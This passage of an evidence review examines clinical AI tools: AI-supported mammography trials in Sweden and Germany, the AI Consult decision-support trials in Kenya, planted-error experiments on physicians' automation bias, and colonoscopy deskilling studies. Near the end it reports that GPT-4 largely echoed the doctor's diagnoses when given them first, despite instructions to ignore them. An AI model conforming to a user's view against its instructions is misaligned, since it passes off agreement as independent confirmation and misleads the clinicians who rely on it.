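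The 20% margin is a value judgement. An increase of that size would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, and the researchers took the saving in radiologists' work into account when they set the margin. A stricter margin might be reasonable for a programme with plenty of radiologists. By a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 20%, and the result would have fallen outside the margin.

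Still, it was sensible to test for non-inferiority. The method removed the second reader from more than nine in ten scans, which helps a programme short of radiologists a lot even if AI prevents no interval cancers.

### Limits of the trial, and a German comparison

All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The unit recalls few women by international standards. Less experienced readers, or readers in a country that recalls many more women, might get different results.

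The trial also does not establish that AI saves lives. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis. Interval cancers are closer to what matters to patients than detections are, but they are still a proxy. Software updates are another problem. The researchers are storing the trial's mammograms to run newer versions on them, but this will test the software's accuracy, not how radiologists respond to it.

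The German study PRAIM covers more clinics and equipment, but its design is weaker. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Each scan still had two human readers. The software was made by Vara, a company whose staff were among the researchers. It tagged scans as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, it displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

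PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. They tended to use it on easier scans. The software rated 59% of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the control group. After adjusting for this and for who read the scans, the researchers estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%.

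The adjustment matters greatly, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers checked it with a placebo analysis, in which a correct method should find no effect. The analysis found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −10% to +12%, so it could have missed a bias large enough to explain much of the 17.6%.

In both studies, radiologists found more cancers with AI, with little or no increase in false alarms. About 70% of the extra cancers in Sweden were invasive, while about 60% of those in Germany were in situ cancers of the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers in Germany was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious worry in Germany, and the Swedish mix of cancers may not appear elsewhere.

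### The remaining reader

MASAI's results apply to the particular way it divided the work between AI and radiologists. Hernström and colleagues report that two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, divided the work differently and found only 4–5% more cancers with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results. The AI could send a scan to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious.

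Even if AI can replace the second radiologist, it may not be able to replace the first, because the radiologists in MASAI did a lot of work that the AI did not. In the first report, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women whose scans the program had labelled extra high risk. Recalling the other 301 automatically would have increased the AI group's recalls by about a third. Radiologists reading alone also found 36 cancers among scans with scores of 1 to 9, and about a quarter of their recalls in that group were for symptoms women had reported, such as a lump.

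The case for removing the radiologist is strongest for scans with scores of 1 to 7, which accounted for about two-thirds of the AI group's readings and yielded six cancers. The German researchers simulated a similar policy, with nobody reading the scans the software tagged as normal. In that simulation, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower.

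These figures justify a trial of that policy, but not its adoption. Six cancers among 40,000 women would correspond to about eight in the full AI group. If all eight had gone undetected and appeared as interval cancers, the AI group would have failed the non-inferiority test, even with slightly fewer interval cancers than the control group. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as they did before.

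That assumption is doubtful, because the Swedish researchers designed their method to change how radiologists read. They expected a low score to make readers slower to recall a woman and a high score to make them more careful about clearing her. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, since false positives did not rise. This is evidence that readers did not accept too many wrong warnings, but it is weak evidence about whether a low score led someone to overlook a cancer. The interval cancer rate is better evidence on that question.

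Readers' behaviour may also change with time. The increase in detection was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and begun to trust it more. More trust could help while the software is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance. Radiologists might also lose some of their own skill. Sánchez reviews one study suggesting that this happened to endoscopists. Screening in MASAI lasted 20 months, which may be too short for either problem to appear.

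## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care, tested on patient outcomes

A trial in Kenya measured whether patients recovered after a clinician used an AI tool called AI Consult, whereas the Swedish mammography trial used interval cancers as a proxy for harm to patients. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its medical records software. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present.

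### How the tool works

In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness because clinicians who are wrong but confident won't ask for help.

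The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the history, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of problems of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her plan unchanged.

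Penda adjusted the instructions to prevent alert fatigue. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, still triggered a red alert.

### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the launch of the second version. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing them its output. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits and scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

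The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI Consult contained a treatment error, compared with about 49% with it. The reduction is substantial, but errors this common must include many that do patients little harm. For example, the physicians could mark down a visit because the clinician left out advice to the patient.

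OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters make it harder for these interests to bias the result, but an independent test was still needed.

The ratings themselves are a bigger problem, because the physicians judged care only from the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A fuller description can make the same care look better. Physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

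The tool's effect also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending this way fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, before this effort, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

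Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not. Chance could explain this difference too, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

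The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events. The researchers lost contact with only 90 patients, so follow-up was much stronger than in the earlier study.

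| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Average antibiotic spending per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The result probably reversed because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, a group with a larger share of its patients there can have a higher failure rate even if the tool helps.

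The adjusted estimate is the better one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could take this to mean that fewer patients with AI Consult had treatment failures, when the raw count was higher in that group. The trial's abstract goes too far in the other direction by stating that the tool did not reduce treatment failure, because the data are compatible with a modest benefit.

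The panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. If half of the notes written without the tool reached a given rating, about 63% of those written with it would.

The trial found no clear difference between clinicians with and without AI Consult in whether they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Clinicians with AI Consult identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers suggest this is because the tool helped clinicians recognise that some patients already had diabetes, but this is a guess.

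Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with AI Consult after adjustment, while running the language model cost 4 cents. Since correct prescribing did not measurably change, clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers compared antibiotic costs after the trial, along with other drug categories, so the difference may be due to chance. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building the software and training staff.

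### How much harm the trial could detect

Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to AI Consult. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the study shows AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. His claim is reasonable if "safely" means without frequent serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

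Suppose the tool seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients. The chance of seeing no such harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 4,693 patients, the trial can therefore rule out a rate above about one in 1,600 with 95% confidence. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate just below this limit would still mean about 250 serious harms each year.

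Even this calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise every harm the tool caused. If AI Consult wrongly reassured a clinician about a child's diagnosis, reviewers might attribute the mistake to the clinician alone. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom bad advice could be especially dangerous.

Comparing the two groups avoids having to judge what caused each event, but there were too few events to estimate the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death or hospital admission runs from 70% lower with AI Consult to 94% higher. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a visible difference does not show that the two groups were equally safe.

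### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up without treatment. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, an expert will count that as an error, but the patient will probably be well within 14 days.

In the 2025 figures, AI Consult prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. If one error in 35 leads to a treatment failure, preventing seven would reduce failures by roughly 0.2 per 100 visits, from 2.0% to 1.8%. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

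Some benefits also appear too late for a short trial to measure. NPR reports the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Had she missed it, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a 14-day trial might well have recorded his visit as a success.

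A better decision can look worse on some measures. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they thought they needed. If a clinician correctly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to visit another clinic.

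Clinicians also don't always follow the advice. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. In some of the others, clinicians may have had good reasons that weren't in the notes. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool flagged injections even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

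Ignoring an alert can also have serious consequences. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the 2025 study after AI Consult produced red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the launch, when alerts did not display reliably, and the researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw these alerts.

Clinicians may also follow the wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits that used the first version of the tool. Clinicians acted on 58% of its harmful recommendations but only 22% of its beneficial ones. This comparison is less alarming than it looks, because in many of the most serious cases the tool had failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could "follow" the harmful advice by changing nothing. Experiments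 that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice can test more directly whether they follow it.

The trial may have understated AI Consult's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, and clinicians who used AI Consult in that study had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Any who then worked without the tool in the trial may have kept those habits. A software error also briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

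### How large a trial would need to be

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. This was very optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. A more plausible benefit would be a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018, this gives 7.84 × 0.0373 / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group. Detecting a halving needs only about 2,300, because the difference is five times as large and the formula squares it.

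This calculation treats patients' results as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, assuming about 90 patients per clinician. On the same assumptions, the larger trial would need about 110,000 patients and 1,200 clinicians in each group.

Penda could not solve this by running the trial for longer with the same staff. The researchers' assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.0056 between patients of the same clinician. A group of 52 clinicians could therefore never provide more information than about 9,300 independent patients (52/0.0056), however many patients they saw. A larger trial would need many more clinicians, probably from several organisations.

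Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial to measure serious events such as deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulty.

### Whether better decisions are enough

One view is that clinics should not adopt a tool like AI Consult until a trial shows that patients do better. Expert ratings of notes are only a proxy for patient outcomes, and AI Consult can improve the notes without improving care, because clinicians can copy its suggestions into them. Ratings also leave out patients who give up waiting, and there may be more of them if longer visits mean that a clinic sees fewer patients. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes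 in both groups, so the longer visits may be avoidable.

The opposing view is that better decisions are a reasonable standard when outcome trials are impractical. Few organisations could run a trial with 2,400 clinicians, and the language model would probably be obsolete by the time the trial finished. For some decisions, there is also already good evidence about what helps patients, such as giving oxygen to an infant whose oxygen is dangerously low. If a tool makes clinicians do this more reliably, there is good reason to expect fewer deaths.

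The second view is more convincing for inexpensive advice that clinicians can reject, especially since this trial makes a large increase in treatment failures unlikely. But the argument depends on the tool improving decisions known to matter, and the evidence for that is mixed. Experts preferred the notes and treatment plans written with AI Consult overall, while the measures of prescribing, high blood pressure and malnutrition showed no clear improvement. This could justify using the tool with close monitoring for rare harms, but it would be a mistake to advertise it as saving lives.

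Outcome trials may be practicable for other tools too. If 15% of patients with sepsis die, a trial would need about 8,500 patients per group to detect a one-tenth reduction in deaths, before allowing for clustering. Hospitals that already use the same sepsis alert could run a trial this large together.

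## Experiments on whether physicians catch wrong AI advice

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers had to judge from the notes whether a clinician was right to follow or ignore an alert. Researchers can test this more directly by putting errors into the AI's advice and counting how many the doctor fails to catch. They use these experiments to study automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. The experiments so far mostly concern wrong recommendations.

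### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. They could consult GPT-4o's advice on each case, or ignore it and use conventional resources.

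Half the physicians received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, calls for subtle, clinically significant errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify.

According to the trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences published in 2025, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. They earned points for each part, so a physician could choose the wrong diagnosis and still get a fairly good score. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group a physician was in.

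Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group also received correct advice in three cases. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the whole difference comes from the other three cases, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their loss was nearer 40 points. This estimate is rough because some physicians may have consulted ChatGPT for only some cases.

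The course on AI clearly did not protect these physicians from the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### What the vignettes leave out

A vignette gives the doctor the relevant facts in a page or so. In a clinic, she would question and examine the patient and choose which tests to order, and any of these steps could reveal that the AI was wrong. She could also ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day. The trial may therefore overestimate how often wrong advice would lead to a wrong diagnosis in practice.

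However, conditions in the trial were easier in other ways. Physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, while the median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, including the conversation with the patient. Errors also affected half the cases in the flawed group. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding mistakes, so a doctor might miss a larger share of errors from a system that is wrong only once in 50 cases. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and these may be easier or harder to notice than errors made by a language model.

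The trial is good evidence that doctors can miss errors they are capable of recognising, but with only 22 physicians in each group, it doesn't establish how often this happens on a ward.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result is the ordinary effect of false information. If a respected textbook wrongly stated that a drug was safe in pregnancy, many doctors would prescribe it, and nobody would call this automation bias. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors accept an error more readily from a machine than from another source.

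The trial cannot show this, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. It would need a third group of doctors who read identical wrong advice but believed a human specialist had written it. If they scored just as badly, the objection would be correct.

That comparison would probably need a larger trial. The researchers planned to recruit 25 physicians per group, which they calculated was enough to detect an 8-point difference. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 5-point difference between machine and specialist would take about 50 × (8/5)² = 128 physicians in total.

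The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so it doesn't show how much harm the errors did. The 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice to the other group. On the same assumption as before, physicians scored about 62% on the three flawed cases. If they would have scored 75% working alone, the errors lowered their score by 13 points. If they would have scored 62% anyway, the errors did no harm, and the whole difference comes from the other group's correct advice.

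The objection is a good one, and it affects which remedy to choose. Teaching doctors to distrust AI will achieve little if they are equally trusting of everything they read. Hospitals still have reason for concern, since a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient even if the doctor would also have believed the same mistake in a textbook.

### Confidence signals and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained planted errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a traffic-light signal for each case.

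According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light's colour depended on the average of confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave the advice. The light was red for an average below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green for an average of 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light.

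Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the original trial because the two trials used different models and physicians. Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Because the score covers all six cases, it combines any benefit from warnings about wrong advice with any harm from warnings about correct advice.

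A more serious problem is that the traffic light may not work on errors that nobody planted. Researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. Language models learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. If all three repeat an outdated fact about a drug, the light will be orange or green even though the doctor needs a warning. One of the three models had also written the original advice. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself.

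Another possible remedy is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that doctors can check it. However, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people can rely too much on AI even when it explains itself. Users often glance at the output and apply a rule of thumb about when to follow it, so they may never examine the explanation. The experiment predates clinicians' widespread use of language models, whose explanations are more fluent and possibly more persuasive.

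Rahdari and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. The clinicians gave the language model plenty of detail, but often skimmed its answer for one fact that confirmed what they thought. They engaged more critically when the researchers laid out the AI's reasoning visually, in parts they could inspect and compare. They also disliked probabilistic language, which could be a problem for confidence ratings. Twelve people are too few to establish how common these habits are, but the study suggests that the way an AI's advice is presented matters as well as its content.

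### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who use AI regularly may become worse at working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. This would weaken human oversight, because a doctor who struggles to find a tumour unaided is less likely to notice that the software has missed one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres switched the software on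 or off according to the date.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which would be a change in attention rather than a loss of skill.

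The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each bowel inspection took.

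Regression to the mean could also explain some of the fall. A centre's unusually high rate in one period is probably partly luck, so it is likely to drop in the next. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Among the endoscopists, the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, the women's patients account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections.

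The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But in Poland, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

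Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them also alternated between working with and without it. If their unaided performance had dropped, the AI would look better by comparison. This is possible, but a change in patients could also explain the Polish data.

Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling in her 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested for a lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and found none. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

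| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds between the periods before and after AI use was 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland is therefore unlikely, although the Norwegian measure excludes small polyps. The results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret because about 17 months passed on average between the first and last periods, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

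The trials also differed in whether the endoscopists were still using AI. Those in Poland used it on some days and worked without it on others, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for doctors who stop, but a hospital that uses AI permanently is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors use the software regularly and have to cope when it fails.

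Other studies report no harm, or even a benefit. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors' learning over such a long period again makes the result hard to interpret. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. Overall, the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

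### When the AI is the better judge

Doctors can trust AI too little as well as too much. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, overruling it can make decisions worse.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier US trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' performance, although the model alone did better than the physicians who used it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different way of working would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both.

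The trial included 70 US doctors and used the same vignettes as Goh and colleagues. In one group, doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the other, doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The researchers used the second group's initial answers as the baseline without AI.

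| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups clearly did better with AI than without it, although some of the seven-point gain in the second group may have come from reviewing the case a second time. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over doctors using it could be due to chance. The researchers scored only 30 of its answers, five for each vignette. The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is apparently the median rounded up.

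When the AI gave a second opinion, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and worsened in 12. This is a good result overall, even though the AI made roughly one case in 12 worse. It is consistent with the Pakistani trial, because doctors in both trials tended to move towards the AI's answer, which helped when the answer was good and hurt when researchers had corrupted it.

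Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first. This rose to 48% when the AI received the doctor's answer first, even though its instructions were to ignore that answer. A doctor might take such agreement as independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own opinion. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's diagnosis.

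Other evidence on combining doctors and language models is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. They could combine only two to estimate the effect on diagnosis and management scores. Doctors with a language model scored 4.9 points higher than doctors without one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher, so a hospital can infer very little from the average about what would happen there.

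In the studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors working with AI did not always do better than the AI. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion. The magazine attributes part of the problem to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate.

Simple arithmetic shows when review improves accuracy. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Suppose the doctor corrects a share *d* of its errors, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers. Accuracy after review is

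*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, which rearranges to *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the doctor must correct errors at more than three times the rate at which she spoils correct answers. If it is right 90% of the time, she needs a ratio above nine.

Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of an AI's errors and overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, her review raises accuracy to about 81%. If it is right 90% of the time, her review lowers accuracy slightly, to 89.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule. The same review could therefore start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves.

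This isn't enough to justify removing the doctor. The formula counts every error equally, but preventing one fatal overdose may be worth several unnecessary blood tests. Vignettes also favour the AI. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the format may give language models an advantage, because their training text includes many similar cases. Vignettes also give the doctor and the software the same written facts, whereas in a clinic the doctor may notice that a patient is confused or too frightened to admit that he has stopped taking his pills. Whether a doctor adds anything should therefore depend heavily on what she knows that the software doesn't.

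### Whether busy clinicians can supervise AI

Even a doctor who could catch the AI's errors needs time to look for them. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output. In *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot be a reliable failsafe. They say clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and often cannot see how the software reached its conclusion.

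In one example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. So she has an incentive to accept the warning even when she thinks it is wrong.

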